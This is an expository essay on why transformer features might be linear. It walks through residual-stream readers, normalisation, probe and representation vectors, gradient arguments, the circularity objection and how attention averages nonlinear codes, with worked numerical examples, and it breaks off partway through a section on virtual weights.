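# Why features would be linear if the components that read them are linear

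## The residual stream, features and two meanings of "linear"

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks store what they have worked out about an input as directions in space. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. On this hypothesis, a property such as "this text is French" corresponds to one direction in the space of those lists, and the property is stronger the further a list extends along that direction. Researchers using word embeddings in 2013 could already subtract "man" from "king", add "woman" and land near "queen", but the hypothesis's name became common much later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also found that its users mean different things by it, and that many of them assume the hypothesis to justify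 their tools without testing it.

One explanation for why features would be linear is that each component that reads them begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. This multiplication can pick out a direction in one step but can do little else. Training would therefore favour features represented as directions, the only format these components can use immediately.

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point. Its direction is where the arrow points, regardless of length. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. For example, (1, −1) · (5, 3) = 5 − 3 = 2. The dot product is large when two long arrows point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. Nearly everything below relies on the fact that multiplying a vector by a matrix means taking the dot product of the vector with each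 row of the matrix.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, which comes from a lookup table. Each layer then computes an output from the current vector and adds that output to it:

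h_l = h_{l−1} + f_{l−1}(h_{l−1})

Here h_l is the vector that enters layer l. Expanding this rule shows that every layer receives the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, each with a weight of one (Kimi Team, *Attention Residuals*, 2026). Attention layers, which move information from one position to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on a single position at a time.

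*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers communicate. Its width, d, ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below therefore outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one, and so do the neurons in the layers above. This imbalance is one reason to suspect superposition, the linear storage of more features than a vector has dimensions.

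No single coordinate of the residual stream is special. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect a feature like "French" to correspond to a single coordinate, and researchers look for it along any direction in the space.

### The readers

A reader is any component that takes input from the stream through a weight matrix. With x for the vector at one position, and normalisation left aside for the moment, a standard transformer has these:

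| Reader | Formula | What the network does with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | q = W_Q x | Takes dot products with the keys of other positions, which set how much attention each one gets |
| Keys | k = W_K x | Supplies the other half of that dot product |
| Values | v = W_V x | Averages them by attention weight and copies the average to the position of the query |
| MLP input weights | W_in x + b | Applies a nonlinear activation function, then adds a projection of the outcome back into the stream |
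| Unembedding | W_U x | Turns the scores, one per token in the vocabulary, into probabilities for the next token |

Every row of every matrix in the table is a reading vector, and its dot product with the stream vector is a single number. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives the sizes for Domyn Edge, a fairly small model from October 2026. The model's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions. In the layers that attend only to nearby text, a query head takes 64 dot products with the stream vector. The MLP layer is 9,728 neurons wide, and the unembedding takes 115,272 dot products, one for each token the model could produce next.

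Almost the first thing a transformer layer does to the shared vector is a plain matrix multiplication. The nonlinear steps (the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the activation function in the MLP) come after it. This is fairly unusual. Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2021 that even ResNets, the most similar architecture in wide use, apply nonlinear functions either to the shared vector itself or whenever a layer accesses it.

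### Normalisation before the read

The "almost" is there because of normalisation. Most current models rescale the vector just before each read, usually with a function called RMSNorm, which divides x by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. If x = (3, 4) and the gains are one, the root-mean-square size is about 3.54 and the output is about (0.85, 1.13). Doubling x to (6, 8) also doubles the size, so the output is the same.

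The gains γ are fixed once training ends, so one can fold them into the next weight matrix. A reader with weight row w then computes (γ ⊙ w) · x / rms(x), which is a dot product with a fixed vector, divided by a positive number that every reader at that point in the network shares. This removes no direction from x. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) contrasts this with LayerNorm, the older alternative, which also subtracts the average entry from every entry and so always removes the direction in which all entries are equal. Losing one direction out of thousands hardly matters to the argument. The two functions are otherwise nearly the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives an identity that rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm with fixed linear steps around it, which the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb.

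Normalisation removes the vector's length, so x and 2x give the same output. If a network recorded how formal a text is only by making the whole vector longer or shorter, no reader could detect it. Normalisation also divides every feature by the same number, which preserves the ratio between two features at one position but not the absolute value of either. A reader therefore gets a feature's strength relative to everything else in the vector, and the same amount of "French" gives a weaker reading when the vector contains much else.

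Length still has an indirect effect. Doubling the vector doesn't change what the next layer reads, but it halves the relative weight of whatever that layer and later ones add. The Kimi Team describes a version of this in ordinary models, where the vector grows roughly in proportion to depth, each layer's contribution gets diluted, and later layers learn to produce larger and larger outputs to compensate.

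Experiments fit the view that the stream carries information mainly in its direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that scrambling one component of the stream by rotation disrupted a model's predictions and generated text far more than weakening the same component did. Weakening one component also changes the direction of the whole vector, so this comparison does not fully separate direction from length. Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), cited in that paper, ran a cleaner test. They rotated each vector while holding its length fixed, and found that model behaviour was much more sensitive to this than to a comparable change in length.

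Some recent designs alter the stream itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two large open models from DeepSeek, describes a stream of several parallel vectors. Before each layer, the model combines them in a weighted sum to get one vector of the usual width, which the layer's own matrices then multiply. *Attention Residuals* replaces the plain sum over earlier layers with a weighted one, and Raschka's gallery lists a block version of this scheme in Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026). In both designs the weights depend on the input and are never negative, so a layer's output reaches later components in the same direction as before, but at a strength that varies from text to text. This is a mild complication of the same kind as normalisation. The first step inside each layer is still a set of dot products with a single vector.

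### The argument of 2022

The term "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network discovers before people do. The third, which they tentatively preferred, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The argument about readers needs only a looser definition, in which a feature is a property of the input whose value the network computes and uses.

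In one sense of the term, a representation is linear if each feature has its own fixed vector and the activation (the vector of numbers at some point in the network) is the sum of these vectors, each scaled by the value of its feature. Only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. The features may depend on the text in very complicated ways. For example, no simple formula over letters can determine whether a sentence is French.

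"Toy Models of Superposition" gives three reasons to expect networks to represent features linearly, and the second concerns the components that read them. A typical layer applies a linear function followed by a nonlinearity. If the previous layer represents a feature linearly, a neuron in the next layer can select that feature through its input weights, so that the feature consistently excites or inhibits the neuron. If the previous layer represents the feature in some other way, the neuron cannot do this in a single step. The paper calls linearly represented features "linearly accessible" for this reason.

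Their first reason concerns the layer that writes a feature rather than the one that reads it. The obvious algorithms for such a layer produce linear representations anyway. For example, a neuron that compares its input with a template fires more strongly the better the match. Their third reason is statistical efficiency. If features have directions of their own, a model built from linear maps may generalise to inputs far from its training examples, where a model that only generalises locally would need new data.

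The original paper gives the argument from readers in four sentences, without a proof or experiment. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a network can use several layers to build nonlinear representations and retrieve information from them, but their intuition was that this is generally inefficient. They also pointed out that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation, measured in arithmetic operations. That makes the intuition reasonable, but it doesn't show how strongly the readers constrain how features are represented.

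### Representation and accessibility

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quotes this passage as an example of two different claims being treated as one. To separate the claims, the paper defines f(ℓ) as the activation for a text ℓ, and z₁(ℓ), …, z_m(ℓ) as the values of m features for that text.

**Linear representation** is a claim about how the activation is put together. There are fixed representation vectors a₁, …, a_m such that, for every text,

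f(ℓ) = z₁(ℓ) a₁ + z₂(ℓ) a₂ + … + z_m(ℓ) a_m

or, with the representation vectors as the columns of a matrix A, f(ℓ) = A z(ℓ).

**Linear accessibility** is a claim about getting a value back out. For feature i there is a fixed reading vector b_i such that, for every text in some set S,

| b_i · f(ℓ) − z_i(ℓ) | < ε

where ε is the error one is willing to accept. Garg and colleagues call b_i a probe vector, after the linear probes that researchers train on activations to test whether such a vector exists.

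Adding a vector to an activation to make a model more cheerful relies on linear representation, while training a probe to detect cheerfulness relies on linear accessibility. The network's next layer also relies on linear accessibility.

The vectors a_i and b_i need not be the same. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors overlap. For a simple numerical example with the same structure, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3 gives the activation 2 · (1, 0) + 3 · (1, 1) = (5, 3). Reading "cat" with its own representation vector gives (1, 0) · (5, 3) = 5 instead of 2, because the result also includes the full happy value of 3. The reading vector b_cat = (1, −1) gives the correct cat value, 5 − 3 = 2, and b_happy = (0, 1) gives the correct happy value,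 3. These reading vectors also recover any other pair of values exactly.

The readings work because the reading vector b_cat is perpendicular to the representation vector a_happy, and b_happy is perpendicular to a_cat. The angle between a_cat and a_happy doesn't matter. When a reading vector is not quite perpendicular to the representation vectors of other active features, those features add an error to the reading, called interference. The distinction between representation and reading vectors also clears up a confusion about sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break activations into features. These networks learn one set of weights to detect each feature and another to rebuild the activation from the detected features, and people have wondered which set gives the feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues answer that a feature has both a representation vector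 and a reading vector, which can point in different directions.

Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. Suppose an activation is a single number, z₁ + 2z₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. This is a linear representation, with 1 and 2 as its (one-dimensional) representation vectors. The four possible combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a lookup table recovers both features perfectly. But a linear reader for z₁ can only multiply the activation by a fixed number b. To read z₁ correctly, b must be close to 1 for the case where only the first feature is present, and 2b must be close to 0 for the case where only the second is, and no value of b meets both conditions.

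The converse also appears to fail. An activation (z, z²) is not a fixed vector scaled by z, yet the reading vector (1, 0) recovers z exactly. However, if z² counts as a second feature, the representation is linear, and Elhage and colleagues warned that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Probe results also depend on this choice. In a case described in Lee and colleagues' survey, researchers trained linear probes on a small GPT model that had learned from Othello game records. The probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99 per cent when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

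Both halves of the 2022 argument therefore need to be more precise. A neuron cannot always select a linearly represented feature in one step, and it can sometimes select a feature in one step from an activation that is not a linear combination of the features one had in mind. A feature must be linearly accessible for a single matrix multiplication to read it. The claim that the whole activation has the form A z is separate and needs further support.

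## From a linear reader to a linear feature

The argument for linear accessibility has three premises. Let z be a single feature and x(c) the stream vector in context c, where c is the text up to and including the current token.

1. A component receives x only through a fixed matrix R, so everything it does depends on Rx.
2. The component needs the value of z at that first step, in Rx itself, before any nonlinear function acts.
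3. The weights stay the same from text to text, so whatever picks z out of Rx must work in every context.

The value is "in Rx" if some fixed weighted sum of the entries of Rx gives it. If φ is the vector of those weights and Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged, then φ · (Rx) = (Rᵀφ) · x, so the weighted sum is the dot product of x with the fixed vector w = Rᵀφ. This means w · x(c) matches z(c) in every context, within whatever error the network can tolerate, which is linear accessibility as Garg and colleagues define it, with w as the reading vector.

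The premise about the fixed matrix is an undisputed description of the architecture. It guarantees that a component cannot distinguish two stream vectors whose difference R sends to zero. If R has the single row (1, 0), then (3, 5) and (3, −40) give the same result. The 64-row query matrices in Domyn Edge, for example, discard at least 2,496 of the stream's 2,560 dimensions. But the premise does not restrict how the network represents information in the remaining dimensions. A network could use a circle, or pack two numbers into one, and leave the decoding to later steps.

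Only the premise about timing rules this out, and that premise concerns what the network computes rather than how its designers wired it. The premise is plausible for value vectors, which the network averages and copies before applying any nonlinear function to them. It is much less secure for an MLP neuron, which applies its activation function straight after the dot product. One argument for the premise is that immediate access takes fewer layers and neurons than later decoding. The idea that networks tend to retrieve information in ways that take little computation is still largely speculative, according to Lee and colleagues, who trace it to Henighan and Olah in 2023.

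Even if one grants all three premises, the conclusion fixes very little about x. When w reads z exactly, one can write

x(c) = (z(c) / |w|²) w + η(c), with w · η(c) = 0

where η(c), the rest of the vector, may depend on the context in any way at all. In a stream of 2,560 dimensions, the requirement pins down one and leaves 2,559 free.

### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

In February 2026 Saurez, Lee and Har tried to turn this argument into a proof that the transformer architecture requires features to be linear. According to their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem, any feature that a transformer communicates through a linear interface must occupy the same subspace in all contexts. A subspace here is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the origin. The interfaces they consider are the unembedding and the pair of matrices that an attention head uses to read a value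 and write the result back to the residual stream.

Call the interface W. By the definition they work with, a feature f comes with a vector φ that recovers the relevant part of the output:

o_f(c) = φ · W x(c) = w_f · x(c), where w_f = Wᵀφ

If two contexts c₁ and c₂ require the same output, then w_f · (x(c₁) − x(c₂)) = 0. The two stream vectors may differ as much as they like at right angles to w_f, but they must agree along it. The proof then splits each stream vector into a relevant part and a remainder,

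x(c) = x_f(c) + η(c), where w_f · x_f(c) = o_f(c) and w_f · η(c) = 0

and defines the subspace S_f as the span of the relevant parts from all contexts, that is, everything one can build by scaling and adding them. S_f contains all the information about f by construction, and the authors argue that it depends only on the feature and the interface.

The algebra up to the split is correct and restates the three-premise argument in other symbols. But the definition already assumes φ, a linear way to decode the feature from Wx. Composing φ with W gives a linear way to decode the feature from x. So the theorem shows that a feature linearly readable from Wx is also linearly readable from x, but not that the features a network uses must be linearly readable from either. If a network packs two numbers into one entry of Wx and unpacks them later, those numbers have no φ, and the theorem does not apply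 to them.

The split is not unique, although the paper says it is. With w_f = (1, 0) and x = (3, 5), the relevant part could be (3, 0) with remainder (0, 5), or (3, −2) with remainder (0, 7), or the whole vector with no remainder. Depending on the choice, S_f could be a single line or the entire space that the activations span. The natural choice is to put the relevant part along w_f. S_f is then always a line, but only because projecting onto a line gives a line, and the line is the same in all contexts because w_f is the same in all contexts.

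A further proposition is meant to show that a yes-or-no feature has a single direction. It holds that a feature with K linearly separable values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a feature with two values needs only one. The proof replaces all the activations that share a value with one representative, such as their average. Two averages always differ by a single vector, however the network encodes the feature, so the bound does not constrain the shape of the two clouds of activations behind them. The paper partly acknowledges this limitation. It states that it does not characterise when a subspace shrinks to one direction, and it exempts features that work through nonlinear gating, such as the queries and keys that control attention.

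Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. They predicted that the activation for a word like "France" points along the direction of the feature it names, so they used the activations for such words as reading vectors, with no training. In the best attention head of Llama-3-8B, this method sorted 84 per cent of animal species into the right one of six classes, and 52 per cent of emotional sentences into the right one of six emotions, where guessing would give about 17 per cent. In the best head of GPT-2 Small, the figures were 88 per cent for languages but only 25 per cent for animals. Such mixed results are what one would expect if linearity were a strong tendency. If it were a necessity, there should be no such exceptions, unless, as they suggest, a feature that fails the test has perhaps not settled into an invariant form.

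### A readable feature on a curve

Even if the proof had no gaps and every feature a network uses were linearly accessible, the activations might not be sums of scaled feature vectors. For example, if the activation is x = (z, z²), then w = (1, 0) reads z exactly. But when z is 1, 2 and 3, the activations are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on a parabola. Their angles to the horizontal axis are 45, 63 and 72 degrees, so no single direction represents "more z".

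In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah reserved the word "linear" for representations in which features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling. The parabola (z, z²) doesn't scale this way, since doubling the activation for z = 1 gives (2, 2), while the activation for z = 2 is (2, 4). Olah considered also requiring features to be "almost linearly readable," but observed that this follows from the other properties when features are one-dimensional and well separated. Being linearly readable does not make a representation linear, however, since a linear reader can recover z from the parabola's first coordinate.

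If a network represents z as the point (z, z²), the curve matters to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour as well as measure it. Adding the vector (1, 0) to the activation (2, 4) gives (3, 4). A component that reads the first coordinate now gets z = 3, while one that reads the second gets 4, the value for z = 2. The network never produces such a vector by itself, and its components will act on conflicting information. Averaging, which attention does constantly, has a similar effect. The average of (1, 1) and (3, 9) is (2, 5), which gives the right average for z but lies off the curve.

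Trained networks may well contain features like this. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls features "value-coding" when their numerical value, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, varies along a linear direction even though the representation breaks the rules of addition and scaling. Its results suggest that deep learning models use some such features, and it treats them as a possible exception to the linear representation hypothesis. They would still fit the argument from readers, which only requires that a dot product return the value.

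Neuroscientists had made much the same argument about brains fifteen years before "Toy Models of Superposition". DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, started from the fact that some neuron has to report whether an object is present, and that one neuron can do little more than take a weighted sum of its inputs and compare it with a threshold. As a face turns, moves and changes size, its images trace out a curved sheet in the space of retinal activity, which has about a million dimensions. The sheets of two faces do not touch, so the retina holds enough information to tell them apart, but the sheets are too crumpled together for a flat plane to separate them. On this view, the visual system reformats the signal in stages until a plane can separate the sheets. In the inferotemporal cortex, at the top of the monkey's object-recognition pathway, DiCarlo and his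 collaborators found that linear classifiers could tell an object's category from about 200 neurons despite changes in position and size, and that nonlinear classifiers did little better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population of neurons from V1, an early visual area. DiCarlo and Cox also found in simulations that a linear readout does not require perfectly invariant neurons. Neurons with only limited tolerance for changes of pose still gave flattened, separable sheets from which one could also read the pose, which was lost when perfectly invariant neurons collapsed each sheet to a point.

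### What training passes back to the writers

So far the argument concerns a finished network. During training, a reader's needs have to reach the layers that write to the stream, and they do so through the gradient. The gradient of the loss (the training error) with respect to a vector lists how fast the loss would rise if each entry of the vector rose a little. Training adjusts the weights so as to move the vector the opposite way. If a reader computes y = Rx, the chain rule of calculus gives

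∂L/∂x = Rᵀ ∂L/∂y

Multiplying by Rᵀ adds up the rows of R, each weighted by one entry of ∂L/∂y. These rows are the reading vectors, so the gradient x receives from this reader is a weighted sum of reading vectors, with no component orthogonal to all of them. This holds for any loss and any number of nonlinear steps after the read.

Suppose the loss is half the squared reading error, L = ½(w · x − z)². Its gradient with respect to x is (w · x − z) w, which always lies along w. For example, if w = (1, 0), the true value is z = 2, and the activation is (1.5, 4), then the reading error is −0.5 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0). A gradient descent step of size one moves the activation to (2, 4), where the gradient is zero. The second coordinate doesn't affect the gradient, so training would have left it unchanged even if it had been −40. If every context's activation ends up on the parabola (z, z²),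 the loss is zero and the gradient will not straighten the curve.

The weights that produce x respond to this signal in two ways. The matrix that writes a layer's output to the stream changes only along w. Weights further back can also shift x in other directions, because they change that matrix's input, but these shifts are side effects that the signal from this reader neither reinforces nor suppresses.

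A real stream has many readers, and their gradients add:

∂L/∂x = R₁ᵀg₁ + R₂ᵀg₂ + …

The gradient with respect to x has one term for every downstream reader, because each later layer's input still contains x. In each term, g is the gradient on that reader's output. (Normalisation adds one more direction, that of x itself, because it cancels any change in length.) Together the readers span the whole space, since the unembedding alone usually has many times more rows than the stream has dimensions. The restriction to the span of the reading vectors is therefore a strong constraint for a single narrow reader but almost no constraint for the network as a whole.

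The number of readers may bear on a problem that Lee and colleagues list as open. The existing proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding, but experimenters keep finding the clearest linear structure, and the most effective interventions, in the middle of the network. If a linear reader were enough to make features linear, the last layer should do at least as well. One possible explanation, which nobody has shown to be correct, is that a vector in the middle has to work for the readers in every later layer, while the last one has a single reader and needs to contain only what bears on the next token.

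The unembedding also compresses the gradient during the backward pass. The gradient on its output has one entry per token in the vocabulary, but only the part that some change in x could produce gets back to the stream. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, found that 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient's size is lost here. They argued that this loss hampers training, and constructed a trivial artificial language that the loss makes hard to learn. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, tested the claim of harm causally by comparing cuts to the backward signal alone with cuts to the unembedding itself. Removing directions that normally reach the stream was harmful, but the experiments did not establish that the natural bottleneck harms training. The part of the gradient that never reaches the stream still trains the unembedding, and removing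 that contribution was also harmful.

As Murugan's last point implies, readers and writers shape each other during training. Readers are fixed only once training ends. Until then, the gradient on R is g xᵀ, which moves each reading vector along the current activation, while writers shift towards what the readers read. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes the "canonical representation hypothesis", which holds that the activations, weights and gradients of any fully connected layer align during training. The directions in which activations vary most would then also be those that matter most to the weights and the loss.

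This kind of alignment does not yet give each feature a single direction. The hypothesis concerns the matrix of average products between an activation's coordinates, which can miss curved relationships between them. If each value of z is as likely as its negative, the average product of z and z² is zero, so the parabola (z, z²) has the same matrix as two unrelated features with the same mean squares. Different components may also read the same feature with different vectors when coordinates are redundant. In the activation (z, z), for example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all read z perfectly.

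Olah's note describes a case where a successful probe would mislead. Suppose a network represents times of the week as a continuous band, with midnight on Tuesday lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. A researcher who decides in advance to look for "Tuesday" will find a direction for it, because each point on the band defines a ray from the origin along which that point's meaning grows stronger. No ray is special, however. The network then has a single feature with several dimensions, and the "Tuesday direction" reflects the researcher's choice of question. Training would need some further pressure to give each feature a single direction rather than just make it readable. Some candidates for that pressure, such as a built-in preference of gradient descent for certain solutions, are rivals to the explanation that features are linear because their readers are.

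### The charge of circularity

Any activation vector x is a linear representation of some set of features. We can define the first feature as the first coordinate of x, the second feature as the second coordinate, and so on. Then x is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a unit vector, and a single dot product recovers each feature exactly. If nothing restricts what counts as a feature, the linear representation hypothesis cannot be false, so we don't need the linearity of the components that read features to explain why it holds.

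Elhage and colleagues ran into this in an appendix on nonlinear codes. Their example packs two numbers p and q, each between 0 and 1, into a single number:

t = (⌊Zp⌋ + q) / Z

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number, and Z is a chosen whole number. With Z = 10, p = 0.37 and q = 0.52, t = (3 + 0.52) / 10 = 0.352. The first decimal place gives p rounded down to a tenth, and the remaining digits give q exactly. No linear reader can get q out of t, since multiplying t by a constant scales the digit from p along with those from q. But treating t itself as the feature makes the representation linear again, and the paper concedes that nonlinear codes in general can be seen as linear ones "with more exotic features".

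Still, they gave non-circular reasons to think that networks seldom use such codes. A network can only approximate a sudden jump like rounding, using steep slopes that may be hard to learn by gradient descent. By their count, packing and unpacking also takes 12 neurons for each of the Z segments, and the code begins to beat a linear one only at 36 neurons. Most importantly, since most of a network's computation is linear, it would have to unpack p and q before doing much with them, so packing would be useful only for saving room in the stream across many layers. This last reason is the argument from readers, and it is not circular because p and q, the quantities the network needs, are specified independently of how it stores them.

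One can also redescribe a system by moving complexity between the code and the decoder. DiCarlo and Cox noted that object recognition can be described as a very complicated decision applied to the raw retinal signal or as a simple decision applied to a reworked one, and that computationally the two descriptions differ mostly in terminology. They preferred the second because a single neuron can carry out the simple decision. Similarly, a transformer's fixed reader, a matrix multiplication, determines where the code ends and the decoding begins, so researchers can't choose that boundary themselves.

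In practice the redescription often happens after the fact. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody can refute the claim that *some* features are linear, because its defenders can reply to each counterexample that this feature was not one of them. Nor can anyone refute the suggestion that a feature that fails the France test has not yet settled into an invariant form. Lee and colleagues want researchers to name the model, the location in it, the feature, the dataset and the error they will accept before they test for linearity. They also separate two claims that researchers tend to conflate. A probe can establish that a linear map recovers the feature from the activation. Showing that the model uses the feature in that form takes an intervention, in which researchers change the feature in the activation and see whether the output changes to match. The argument from readers is about use,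 so probes alone cannot confirm it.

The Othello probes are a good test of this standard. Researchers switched from probing for black and white pieces to probing for the player's own pieces and the opponent's. Judged by probe scores alone, they seem to have just tried features until one fit. The switch is a discovery about the network if editing the activation along the new directions changes the moves the network then predicts.

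Some experimental evidence suggests that restricting the decoder to linear maps makes a claim about a network harder to satisfy by accident. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a method that matches a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm the network might be running. Researchers choose a map from activations to variables, use it to swap a variable's value between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the network's own performance was still changing, so such a map can evidently supply whatever the network lacks. With linear maps, the match followed the network's performance more closely. The paper leans towards the linear hypothesis on this evidence but acknowledges that it cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes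 scored higher than the network itself, so even a linear map may perform some of the computation it is supposed to detect.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, answer the charge of circularity with a theorem. Suppose that activations have the form A z, with M features of which at most K are active at once, that A is well enough behaved that one can recover the features from the activation, and that the inputs are varied enough to exercise every combination of K features. Then no alternative set of features can describe the same activations exactly with fewer than K active at a time, and the only alternative with the same M and K is a renumbering of the original features. An alternative with fewer than M features must, for some input, use at least 2K of them. Exotic features are therefore possible, but they require either a longer list of features or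 more of them active at once. Treating the coordinates of x as features, for instance, gives a short list, but nearly all of the features are active all the time.

Their informal example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins one word, "sidewalktree", for the pair. The word is useful until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That requires a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk, so the description takes two words instead of the one word "tree".

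The theorem leads to testable predictions. If a preferred set of features exists, sparse autoencoders of different sizes should find the same features. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger one they trained. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method for finding important directions. This is decent evidence that the word "feature" refers to something real, at least for the output vectors of embedding models.

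However, the theorem supports the additive form A z without assuming that readers are linear. It requires only that some procedure, no matter how nonlinear, can recover the features from the activation.

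## Value vectors and the unembedding

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) built the theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* on two readers, attention values and the unembedding. These are the natural candidates because the network uses their outputs without first passing each one through an activation function. An attention head averages value vectors and copies the average to another position. A softmax directly follows the unembedding, but it preserves the differences between logits (the scores for the possible next tokens).

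### What an attention head copies

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues wrote the work of a head as three steps. Let x_j be the stream vector at position j, and let A_ij be the share of its attention that position i gives to position j:

v_j = W_V x_j (compute a value vector at each position)

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j (average the value vectors)

h_i = W_O r_i (project the average back into the stream)

Substituting each line into the next gives

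h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The attention weights A_ij are never negative and add up to one. A softmax computes them from the queries and keys, so the head as a whole is not linear in the stream. But once the weights are fixed, the rest of the head is linear. The weights determine which positions the head reads from, and the matrix W_O W_V determines what it reads from each position and how it writes the result to the stream. This matrix is as wide as the stream, but its rank is at most the head dimension, often 64 or 128.

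Suppose the stream at each position is a sum of representation vectors, x_j = Σ_f z_f(j) a_f. Then the head's output is

h_i = Σ_f z̄_f W_O W_V a_f, where z̄_f = Σ_j A_ij z_f(j)

This is again a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature. The representation vector of feature f has changed from a_f to W_O W_V a_f, and its value is now the weighted average over the attended positions. If "French" has the value 1 at two positions and 0 at a third, and the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new value is 0.8.

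Attention also preserves linear accessibility. If a later component reads the output with a vector w, then w · h_i = Σ_j A_ij (b · x_j), where b = (W_O W_V)ᵀ w. If b reads z to within ε at every position, w reads the attention-weighted average of z to within ε, because an average of errors cannot exceed the largest error.

### Averaging a code that is not linear

The packed code that Elhage and colleagues described in 2022 does not survive averaging so well. With Z = 4, it is

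t = (⌊4p⌋ + q) / 4

The whole-number part of 4t gives p rounded down to a multiple of 0.25, and the remainder gives q. Take two positions that both have q = 0.5, one with p = 0 and the other with p = 0.25. Their codes are 0.125 and 0.375. A head that attends to them equally produces the average, 0.25. Since 4 × 0.25 = 1, this decodes to p = 0.25 and q = 0, even though q was 0.5 at both positions.

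The size of the error depends on how the head divides its attention:

| Weight on the second position | Average t | p and q decoded from t | p and q averaged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 0 and 0.7 | 0.05 and 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.225 | 0 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.125 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.25 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
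| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.5 |

The decoded q is right only when the average of ⌊4p⌋ is a whole number, for example when all the attended positions fall in the same quarter.

A head that attends to a single position avoids the problem only if it puts all its weight there. Suppose it puts 0.9 of its weight on the second position and the rest on a position where it reads zero. Then t shrinks from 0.375 to 0.3375, which decodes to p = 0.25 and q = 0.35. If the network had stored p and q in separate coordinates, both would have shrunk by a tenth and kept their ratio.

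One can turn this into a general argument. Suppose that some decoder D, however complicated, has to recover the average of z from the averaged activation, whichever positions the head attends to and whatever the weights. With the head's own matrices absorbed into D, the requirement is

D(Σ_j A_j x_j) = Σ_j A_j z_j

If a function maps every weighted average of its inputs to the same weighted average of its outputs, it is a dot product plus a constant. Putting all the weight on one position then gives z = w · x + β for some fixed w and β, so z is linearly accessible apart from a constant, which a bias can supply. This argument doesn't need the premise about timing, since D may include any number of nonlinear layers. It assumes instead that the network needs the average for a wide range of mixtures.

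Some heads will not satisfy that assumption. The positions a head attends to may always have the same value of p, or the head may attend almost exclusively to one position. The network could also unpack t in an MLP layer before the head reads it, though this would take extra neurons. So averaging is a good reason to expect linear accessibility in the middle of a network, but only for features that heads blend. It is not a reason to expect features to lie on straight lines, since the parabola (z, z²) also passes the test because z can be read linearly from its first coordinate.

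### Virtual weights

Because layers only ever add to the stream, a later layer can read an earlier one's output directly, even with many layers in between. If an early layer writes W_out y, the later layer computes

W_in x = W_in W_out y + W_in (everything else in the stream)

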